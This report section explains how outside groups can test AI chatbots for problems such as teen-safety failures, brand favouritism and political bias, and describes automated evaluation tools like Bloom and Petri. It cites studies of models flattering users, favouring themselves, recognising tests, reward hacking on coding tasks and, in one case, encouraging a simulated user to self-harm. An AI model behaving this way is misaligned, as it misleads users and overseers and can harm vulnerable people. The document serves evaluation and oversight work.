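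A child safety group's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens covers several concerns, but it includes a well-designed test of whether ChatGPT directs a teenager in crisis to help. The researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT supplied a hotline number for 33% of those 201 prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. References to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

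The test is stronger because psychiatrists decided which prompts needed a crisis response, so the testers couldn't change the standard after seeing the answers. The other 189 prompts can be used to check whether a chatbot is simply giving everyone a hotline number. The earlier results serve as a control, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same period, so the new mode may not have caused the decline.

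Counting hotline numbers also misses much of what makes an answer good. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in crisis situations had generally become shorter and better in substance. In one case, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger in a teenager with an eating disorder and told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The product can improve while the hotline count falls, and a parent would want to know about both.

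The main dispute was over parental alerts. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in sessions of up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. According to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), OpenAI then told the institute that alerts start working only three hours after the accounts are linked. In a statement to Marketplace, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

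Common Sense Media replied that only some of its accounts were within the three-hour window. It had also checked with OpenAI before testing that the features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. This partly answers the objection, since any account past three hours should have produced an alert. But OpenAI employees review flagged messages before contacting a parent, and the company aims to do this within an hour, so an alert sent on time could still arrive after a short session had ended.

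In its broader testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with longer conversation histories. So the alerts can work, and new accounts may not represent a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months. The testers could have avoided much of the argument by linking the accounts a day early, recording the time of every message and watching the parent accounts for a day afterwards. They could also have kept a set of new accounts, because a family that turns on the controls during a crisis would want to know about the three-hour wait.

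Some of the other findings needed no statistics, because one demonstration shows that a control can be bypassed, and OpenAI can check it in a minute. Teenagers could leave the study hours their parents had set by deleting the "@study" prefix, and could skip the tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer".

### Voting advice with a known answer

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could define a correct answer more easily. Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it tested four chatbots as voting aids and compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties. It gave the chatbots voter profiles based on positions on political issues. A profile built from one party's positions should produce a recommendation for that party, so the authority didn't need a panel to judge the advice.

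Either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in about 56% of the advice, and in more than 80% of the advice from one chatbot. Some parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their positions. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it.

This design is close to what the consumer association needs, because its flip test also has an expected result. The weakness is again a lack of realism, since few voters type in a complete set of political positions, and a chatbot might do better or worse with someone who mentions only rent and immigration. The test also shows that the advice was skewed, but not why. The two parties were prominent in the news, and a model trained on more text about them could produce the same pattern as one with a political preference.

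### Tests that a buyer commissions

Charities and regulators usually test a product after millions of people have started using it. A company that builds a service on somebody else's model can commission a test before launch and give the evaluator access that an outsider wouldn't get. Singapore has tried to make such testing routine. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital, for example, entered a tool for summarising medical reports.

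Each pair had to decide what could go wrong in that use and how to measure it, which turned out to be a large part of the work. A hospital, for instance, cares whether a summary leaves out a finding that changes the patient's treatment. The pilot's report, published in May 2025, advised deployers to test what matters in their own setting and not to expect suitable test data to exist already. It also advised testers to look inside the application, because a wrong answer could come from the document search, the model or a later filter. It recommended using judge models with skill and caution.

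A supermarket chain could commission this kind of test before licensing a shopping assistant from a technology company. It could ask the tester to run the flip test on the chain's own catalogue and to examine the search results as well as the final recommendation. It could also refuse to sign until the supplier fixed any bias, which would give it more influence over the developer than most charities have.

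However, the supermarket might not want to test for everything that worries its customers. A bias towards its own brand would be profitable, and customers have no say in the testing. A deployer is independent of the company that made the model but not of the finished product, so its tests count as commissioned tests only when the concern is about the supplier. The pilot also relied on volunteers, who were probably more willing than most companies to have their systems examined.

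Singapore followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The sandbox still matches deployers with testers, and it also covers AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, and risks such as data leaks. Members of the public can't use it to have someone else's chatbot tested.

### Public bodies that can order a test

A regulator with legal powers can demand access to a model instead of relying on the public product or on volunteers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which others build products on. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate such a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to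 carry out the evaluation and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can audit whether a provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient. It can also investigate EU-level systemic risks from the most capable models, meaning risks that could spread widely because of a model's abilities or reach. An evaluation of this second kind can target a single danger.

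Several others can prompt the Commission to act, but none of them can force it to run a test:

- The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Act names such an alert as a particular reason to investigate systemic risk.
- A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds its own AI system on the model, can lodge a complaint that the model's provider has broken the Act. It has to set out the facts and the provisions concerned.
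- A national market surveillance authority, the body that supervises AI products in a member state, can ask the Commission to use its powers when this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work.

The consumer association isn't on this list. The Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected infringement to a national authority, which could then approach the Commission. The association could also publish its own test and hope that the scientific panel notices. Either way, it would have to connect its concern to an obligation in the Act or to a systemic risk. Evidence that a model helps teenagers plan attacks might meet that standard, but evidence that a shopping assistant favours its maker's kettles almost certainly wouldn't. If that bias came from the retailer's instructions rather than the model, an evaluation of the model could also miss it.

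## Turning a concern into something that can be measured

A concern is ready to test when the requester can say which results would show that it was wrong. "The shopping assistant is biased" doesn't meet that standard. If the assistant recommends a rival's kettle, the consumer association can reply that the bias shows up elsewhere, and if it recommends the retailer's own, the retailer can reply that its kettle was better. Many tests fail at this stage, before anyone has sent the system a message, and running more scenarios doesn't fix them.

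### From a worry to a claim

The requester starts by naming a behaviour that a stranger could recognise in a transcript, such as picking one kettle over another, rather than a judgement such as "biased". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and recommends defining precisely what is being measured, noting what the definition leaves out, and scoring each part separately. For example, favouritism in the assistant's search would need a separate score from favouritism in its final pick.

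The requester and evaluator then decide how to treat unclear cases, such as when the assistant recommends both kettles or refuses to choose. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Anthropic's Claude models favoured themselves in decisions where one option was connected to them. Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often when it had more room to reason, but mostly because it recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how the test scores refusals, which may leave a shopper without a recommendation.

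People often work out what they mean only by looking at examples. In *Kaleidoscope*, Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) had 13 Reddit users use a research prototype to test automatic comment moderation. Users started with a few comments that illustrated a concern, and the prototype found similar ones for them to include or reject. As they sorted the comments, their idea of the concern sometimes widened, narrowed or split in two. The association could do the same with a few dozen trial transcripts before it settles its definition.

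Next, they choose which situations the result will describe. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts, but estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Both findings can be right, because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics. Someone who does ask about politics learns very little from the second finding. Similarly, the retailer could truthfully report a tiny rate of favouritism by counting all conversations, including those about parcel tracking.

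A rate also needs a comparison. Testing another company's assistant shows whether the behaviour is unusual, although the whole industry may share the fault. Testing an earlier version shows whether an update made things worse. Giving a human adviser the same listings shows how much favouritism shoppers would face anyway. But assistants, versions and people differ in many ways, so none of these comparisons isolates the cause. Rerunning the same scenario with one detail swapped does isolate it, but can't show whether the effect is large by normal standards. The association therefore uses the swap and also tests two other assistants.

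Finally, they set the threshold for alarm before anyone sees a result. Zero is rarely a sensible threshold, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity showed some bias under its strict scoring rules. A more sensible one is the smallest effect that would leave a meaningful number of shoppers with a worse or more expensive kettle.

The association's threshold of 10 percentage points turns its worry into a testable claim, which a well-measured gap of two points would refute.

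### When a test measures something else

A refutable claim can still rest on a bad measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. There are several ways to lose it:

- The test may cover only part of the concept. OpenAI left web search out of its political-bias test because separate systems find and select the sources. The test therefore can't detect an answer that is slanted because of the pages behind it.
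- Something unrelated may affect the score. If a test accepts answers only in a strict format, a model can lose marks for the format when it knew the answer.
- The scenarios may differ from the situations that matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that were easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger ones.
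- The judge may apply a different definition. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two judge models that received the same criteria for even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers when one of them was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down.
- The system may recognise the test and behave differently. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, asked people and AI models to rank prompts by how likely a real person was to type them. The models picked out the formulaic prompts much more sharply than the people did. He didn't test whether recognising a prompt changed a model's answer.

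These problems are common in published benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. At least 27% took some of their questions from data that was easy to get, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half offered evidence of construct validity. The 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same benchmark, so these percentages are approximate.

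Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same weakness in benchmark scores. Two tests should rank models more similarly when they measure the same thing than when they measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on the question-answering benchmark BBQ, a common measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A model may therefore score well on BBQ largely because it reasons well.

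Weak agreement between bias benchmarks means that a requester can't rely on a benchmark's label. It doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because two tests can measure different but legitimate kinds of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. Someone worried about how a model treats job applicants should read BBQ's questions before relying on that score.

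### A flip test for the shopping assistant

A small version of the association's flip test has 100 pairs of scenarios. The two versions in each pair swap the retailer's and a rival's names but keep the same prices, reviews, wording and order of listings. The evaluator runs each version once, in a new conversation, producing 200 transcripts. Each pair has one of four outcomes, shown here with invented figures.

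| What the assistant does across the two versions | What it suggests | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same listing both times | The name didn't change the choice | 70 |
| Picks the retailer's name both times | The choice moved towards the retailer | 18 |
| Picks the rival's name both times | The choice moved towards the rival | 8 |
| Makes no clear pick in at least one version | Needs a separate look | 4 |

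Reporting only that the assistant followed the retailer's name in 18 pairs would be misleading, because answers also change by chance. An assistant that tossed a coin for every answer would pick the retailer's name twice in about 25 pairs out of 100, and the rival's name twice in about 25 more. The evidence of favouritism is the difference between the two counts, which here is 10 pairs. Some of that difference may be luck, since there were only 26 shifts in total.

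The same result can also sound larger or smaller depending on whether it is counted in pairs or in answers. If *N* is the number of pairs with clear picks, *H* the number that follow the retailer's name and *R* the number that follow the rival's, then the share of answers that pick the retailer's name is ½ + (*H* − *R*) / 2*N*. With these figures it is 55%. A difference of about 10 points between the two kinds of shift is thus about 5 points above an even split, so anyone setting a threshold has to state which measure it applies to.

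Shifts towards the rival also matter in their own right. An assistant might favour its maker's kettles and a rival's headphones, and the two biases would cancel out in the total. A developer worried about accusations of favouritism might also have overcorrected, making the assistant favour rivals. The evaluator should report the number of shifts in each direction, broken down by type of product if there are enough pairs.

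The swap has to change only the name. A review that mentions the brand, or a well-known model number, would let the assistant identify the kettle's real brand. Keeping the listings in the same order ensures that an assistant that always picks the first one is correctly placed in the top row of the table. It also helps to include control pairs that swap the names of two brands unconnected to the retailer, to show how often any change of name alters the choice.

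*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies a similar design to international conflicts, using legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, with control pairs as a baseline. Two of the Qwen3.5 models were the most sensitive to which countries were involved. They also rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced the two Qwen models' bias scores. A one-sided refusal is a different kind of unequal treatment from a slanted analysis, so unclear picks have their own row in the table.

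Flip tests could become a routine check on AI systems. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of tests, with regular rankings that journalists could use. To test loyalty, the evaluator would swap the organisation, ideology or client that a position belongs to and measure how much the model favours its maker. To test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the evaluator would ask for a judgement where one answer flatters the user, then change the scenario so that the opposite answer does. If the model gives the flattering answer both times, it is following the user rather than the evidence. The service is only a proposal, and Forethought admits that most people would never look up the scores.

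### Political bias, a harder case

An evaluator can make two kettle listings identical, but people disagree about what equal treatment of two political positions would look like. OpenAI published its measure of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed five weeks later. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a third measure, developed at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a fourth approach, which was to ask the public.

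| Measure | What counts as bias | What gets scored | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving opinions as the model's own, covering one side unasked, or refusing without good reason | Single answers to about 500 prompts, on 100 topics from five political angles | GPT-5 thinking |
| Anthropic | Giving opposing requests unequal help; refusals and mentions of the other side get separate scores | Answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
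| Phan and colleagues | Framing counterpart subjects differently, or giving unhelpful answers | Answers to 1,000 pairs of requests about 50 pairs of subjects | GPT-5.5 |
| Polarization Research Lab | A partisan slant that readers perceive | Answers from 24 models on 30 topics | 10,007 Americans |

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of rent control and another asks for one against it. The assistant writes three detailed paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second. OpenAI's method scores each answer separately and allows one-sided coverage when the user requested it, so both could pass. Anthropic's method compares the two answers and would mark the pair down. Suppose instead that two angry users ask opposite questions, and the assistant answers both equally thoroughly but makes both users angrier. Anthropic's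 main score could be high, while OpenAI's method would penalise both answers for escalation.

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test as well as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, but only 39.3% and 38.0% on their measure of consistent framing. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements. Adding the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website raised Opus 4.7's framing score to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

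The independent measure also has validity problems. Its pairs include Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, Empathy and Logic, and the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. These differ in far more than their politics, so a fair writer might well describe them differently. The Helpfulness Consistency score averages how helpful each answer is on its own, so a model that refused every request from both sides would get the lowest score despite being perfectly consistent. The researchers also used these scores to judge a training method they were promoting.

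The companies' results need similar care. Anthropic tested its own models with its even-handedness instructions but tested GPT-5 without any, and it used a Claude model as the scorer. However, models from Google and xAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic's, and GPT-5's even-handedness judgments matched Claude's 92% of the time, so the test doesn't simply favor Anthropic's models.

Asking the public avoids relying on an AI judge, but it measures perceived slant. In that study, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. This measure suits a concern about public trust, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because readers can perceive an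 accurate answer as slanted.

Asking the model about its own politics is even less useful. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models described themselves as centrist, while their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat (2026) found that a model's position on such questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes when detecting political bias in text. Someone worried about how a model sorts news articles should therefore test it on news articles.

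### Who should define the concern

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has an agreed definition of political bias or an agreed way to measure it. Somebody still has to choose one for each test, and there is a good argument that it should be the requester:

1. A word such as "bias" covers several behaviours, and a system can show one without the others.
2. Choosing which behaviour to test means deciding which harm matters, and technical skill doesn't settle that.
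3. The people who raised the concern usually know the harm better than the developer does, and the developer gains from a definition that its product already meets.
4. A test of a different behaviour leaves the original concern unanswered, however carefully the evaluator runs it.

So the requester should decide what counts as the behaviour, and the evaluator should decide how to measure it. The political measures show how much the definition can change the verdict. It is less certain that requesters know the harm best. The consumer association reads complaints that the retailer may never see, but it also gets more attention for an alarming result. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, Reddit users turned personal experience and community rules into tests for concerns such as "colorism", which would be hard to capture with a fixed sentence template. But the study had only 13 of these users,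 and nobody compared their definitions with a developer's.

The main objection is that requesters can word a question so that it leads to a particular answer. They can do this without meaning to, as Chalkidis found when he measured the political stance of GPT-5.4 mini on a scale from −2 to +2. He asked for information about climate change in what he intended to be neutral wording. Requests built from sentence templates gave an average of −1.63, strongly towards urgent climate action, while more natural requests written by another AI model gave −0.39. The templates contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which apparently led the model to treat the problem as severe. Chalkidis had already rejected a more loaded phrase. Nobody knows the model's true stance, so the result from the natural requests isn't necessarily right, but a campaigner could have chosen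 either figure. Gupta and colleagues found that even the choice of AI model to write the scenarios can change their political slant.

The requester and evaluator can register the test before the first run by giving someone independent a dated copy of the definition, the rules for unclear cases, the scenarios, the comparison, the threshold and the planned analysis. Finke and Casper publicly registered their study of corporate loyalty. Automated tools make part of this easier. Gupta and colleagues' software builds a test from a single file containing the description of the behaviour, any examples and the settings. They tell users to cite that file with every result to make the results reproducible, but an evaluator could also deposit it before starting.

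Registration stops people from changing the question after they see the answer, but it doesn't make a loaded question fair. The requester should therefore show the draft to the developer and to someone who expects the opposite result, and record any objections it rejects. A flip test gives some further protection because any slant in the shared wording affects both versions. The association can still revise its definition as often as it likes during the trial stage, provided it then tests the final version on new scenarios.

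If the association published everything in advance, the retailer could adjust its assistant to pass those exact scenarios. Forethought suggests varying the methods from time to time to make scores harder to game. For a single test, the association could publish the definition and threshold at the start and keep the scenarios sealed until the last run is over.

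## Generating and scoring the test cases automatically

Once the consumer association has settled its definition, somebody still has to write the scenarios and read the results. Reading 4,500 transcripts at two minutes each would take one person 150 hours. For the kettle test, a short program can count which listing the assistant picked, but other concerns are harder to measure. If the association also suspects that the assistant flatters shoppers into spending more, it needs a wide range of conversations and a judgment about each one. AI models can now write and judge those conversations at a cost a charity can afford.

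The best-documented tool for this is Bloom, the software that Anthropic released in December 2025 for anyone to use.

### How Bloom works

The user starts by writing the file that describes the behaviour, called a seed, which also sets which models to use and how long the conversations run. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it comes about and why it matters. Later stages reuse this account, partly because it makes the models less likely to refuse work on an unpleasant subject.
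2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one covers the situation, the imaginary user, the instructions that the tested model will receive and how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. It adapts to the replies and stops when it has brought out the behaviour or run out of turns.
4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Another judge then writes a report on the whole set.

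Gupta and colleagues, who built Bloom, used it to test for "delusional sycophancy", which means going along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. For example, a model might encourage someone who claims to communicate telepathically with their pet. Their seed contained a definition and two real examples. They tested each of 16 models on three sets of 100 scenarios, with five turns per conversation.

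The main result is the elicitation rate, here the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. In Anthropic's published chart, it was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model playing the user was trying to bring the behaviour out, so the 88%, like the 53% in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's ChatGPT test, doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in real conversations.

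Gupta and colleagues say that their four tests took a few days to plan, refine and generate, but they don't say how much they cost. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives the cost of a simpler automatic test. The researchers generated 200 questions for each odd habit they were looking for, and a judge model answered six yes-or-no questions about the replies. Testing 25 versions of a model took about 87.5 minutes and cost $92.50, or $3.70 per version. Long conversations would cost more, and the figure leaves out the time people spend defining the behaviour and checking the results. Even so, most of the association's €30,000 would probably go on people rather than computing.

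### Can it find a behaviour that is there?

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters people, so there is no correct answer to compare Bloom's results with. Gupta and colleagues instead created models with known faults by instructing Claude models to show ten odd traits, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Bloom ran 50 scenarios on each instructed model and 50 on the ordinary version. The researchers hid the instruction from the judge and from the model playing the user.

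Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits. For example, the ordinary model defended objects in almost none of the transcripts, while the instructed one did so in about 70%.

The tenth trait was self-promotion. When the seed included example transcripts, the ordinary model had a rate of about 65% and the instructed one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the instructed one. They may be right, but the scenarios may also have invited boasting. Bloom's summary of the ordinary model's results describes it as promoting itself "when explicitly prompted". Either way, someone who had tested only the instructed model would have attributed its 57% rate to the instruction.

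The test was also fairly easy. The researchers used the same description to instruct the odd model and to generate the scenarios, so the behaviour closely matched what Bloom was testing for. A retailer's assistant won't follow the association's wording, and a slight bias from training could be much harder to spot than a trait a model was told to display. The validation is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, well-described behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a low rate means the behaviour is absent.

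### How reliable are judge models?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 judge models score the same ones. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Five of the results were:

| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
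| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers refined the judging instructions by correcting these models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most closely on very low and very high scores, which helps when all that matters is whether a transcript reaches 7. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so a judge could do well overall and still be poor at recognising the one behaviour a requester cares about.

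Some judges also give the same transcript different scores when they score it again. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot. A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines this problem by comparing two judge models with nine people, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Because the people agreed so closely, inconsistency among them can't explain much of the difference between their scores and a judge's.

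Other studies suggest that reliability depends on what the judge has to decide. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge model decided whether a response broke a particular written rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges rated broader traits and did worse. Their ratings correlated with human ratings of the same responses at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, a trait close to flattery. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. Judges may therefore rank several assistants in roughly the right order while misreading many individual transcripts.

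*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on the same answers in six languages. The judges were more consistent on obvious harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give it, and the other judges mostly disagreed. The study had no human scores, so it can't show which judge was right. But the association would get very different results from Haiku than from another judge unless its rubric specified whether an AI model should give such advice.

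Vishnubhotla and colleagues also warn that high agreement percentages can mislead. Suppose an assistant flatters the shopper in 5 transcripts out of 100. A judge that always answers "no" would agree with a careful human reader 95% of the time but miss all 5 cases. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two scorers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. In *EUDAIMONIA*, it was 0.71 between the judge and people, compared with 0.76 between people.

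### How the choice of testing model changes the result

The result depends heavily on which model writes the scenarios and plays the user, though a requester may expect it to depend only on the assistant and perhaps the judge. This matters more to a requester than the judge's correlation, because an evaluator could choose the model for convenience and never mention it.

Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 political questions from the same definition of bias. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a strong Democratic charge, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative charge, and almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. The questions from Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok mostly called for opinions, while those from GPT-5 and Kimi were mostly about policy. When the researchers let Claude search the web and pointed it to the two main US parties' websites, its questions also became mostly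 neutral and about policy.

Charged prompts brought out more bias in OpenAI's own test, so GPT-5's neutral questions could make a model look fairer than Grok's more charged ones would. A requester could easily miss this effect, because the evaluators using GPT-5 and Grok could both truthfully say that they had used the same definition and a standard tool.

The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios. For growing peppiness, the instructed and ordinary versions differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale with most of these models, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have missed the trait.

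Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found similar problems with Petri, a related tool for exploring how a model misbehaves. In Petri, one model both writes the scenario and runs it. They tested coding assistants for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) and "reward hacking" (using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible task). Each figure below is an average of 20 runs, scored from 1 to 10 by the same three judges.

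| Behaviour | Model tested | GPT-5.6 Sol runs the test | Grok 4.5 runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Grok got higher scores in three of the four comparisons and a lower score in the other, although that last difference could be due to chance. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the choice of model by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

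Extra background material changed the scores even more. When Grok tested another copy of Grok for reward hacking, giving the tester a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.78 to 1.32. Giving it a description of a related benchmark, along with transcripts from that benchmark, raised the average to 9.07. Across the tests, the description alone accounted for most of the increase from adding both. Slater and colleagues don't know why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have made the tester less inventive, or the tested model may take fewer shortcuts when the work looks real. If the second explanation is right, the simpler scenarios exaggerated the problem. The researchers advise evaluators to pilot a test with several testing models.

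Comparisons between assistants are more stable than single scores, but they can also change with a test's settings. Gupta and colleagues varied the settings of their self-preference test on four Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three changed, especially when the testing model was allowed more or less reasoning. The association's kettle test is partly protected from such changes because its threshold is a difference between assistants that all receive the same listings. A threshold such as "no more than 10% of transcripts" would be much less protected.

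### Other ways to write the tests

A fixed question set removes one source of variation, because every model gets the same words. DarkBench, for example, includes 110 prompts that ask for comparisons between AI companies and their products, to measure brand bias. But published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and they can stop being a useful test as models improve. Bloom avoids these problems by writing new scenarios each time, which makes two runs harder to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* makes the same criticism of Petri, which by default invents new user replies and surroundings in each run.

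Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is a poor choice when two scenarios must differ by exactly one word, as in a flip test. The association could still use Bloom to draft realistic shopping questions. Staff would remove the bad ones and freeze the rest, and an ordinary program would then swap the brand names. Bloom can also send fixed questions word for word in single-question tests.

People and models can also write tests together. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) built AdaTest++, an early research tool for this. A person typed a request such as "Write sentences about friendship", a model suggested test cases, and the person marked the tested system's answers as a pass, a fail or "Not Sure". The tool put the unsure cases in a separate folder so that users could return to them as their idea of the problem became clearer.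 The researchers also watched six experts on algorithmic harm and turned their strategies into templates for less experienced users. One expert, for instance, tested negation because they remembered from earlier research that models struggle with it.

Industry practitioners used AdaTest++ on two commercial systems and found failures in 26 topics, some of which had received little attention before. They were using the tool to look for failures, so their results don't measure how often those failures happen. AdaTest++ gives the person more control over each test than Bloom does, so a requester who knows the harm well may want to borrow its approach when writing the seed.

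Other tools start with a described behaviour and search for prompts that produce it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this search. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, uses the approach to find rare behaviour that a few hundred ordinary scenarios would probably miss. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this work, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes how the model Qwen encouraged a simulated user in despair to injure themselves.

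A prompt optimised by a search can show that a behaviour is possible without showing that it is common. Transluce tries to address this with a "propensity bound", which its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written criterion. A high bound would confirm a concern, but a low one wouldn't rule it out, because the true rate could be much higher.

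Some newer methods search more widely. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at Transluce, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 automatically elicited patterns of behaviour. Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming looks for whole categories of realistic questions that lead a model to break a stated principle. A category is more useful to a requester than a single strange prompt because real users are likely to ask other questions in it. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) instead extends Bloom by steering the tested model's choice of words towards the behaviour, so its results can't be used to estimate how the model behaves without steering.

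### Bloom's successor and the remaining limits

In 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. Petri's third version includes Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for the combined tool, lists more than 20 ready-made behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and political bias. Users can also describe their own in plain language. The tool saves the scenarios, the scoring rubric and its description of the behaviour as text files that people can edit before the test begins. Running it requires typed commands and paid access to the models, so most ordinary users would need help.

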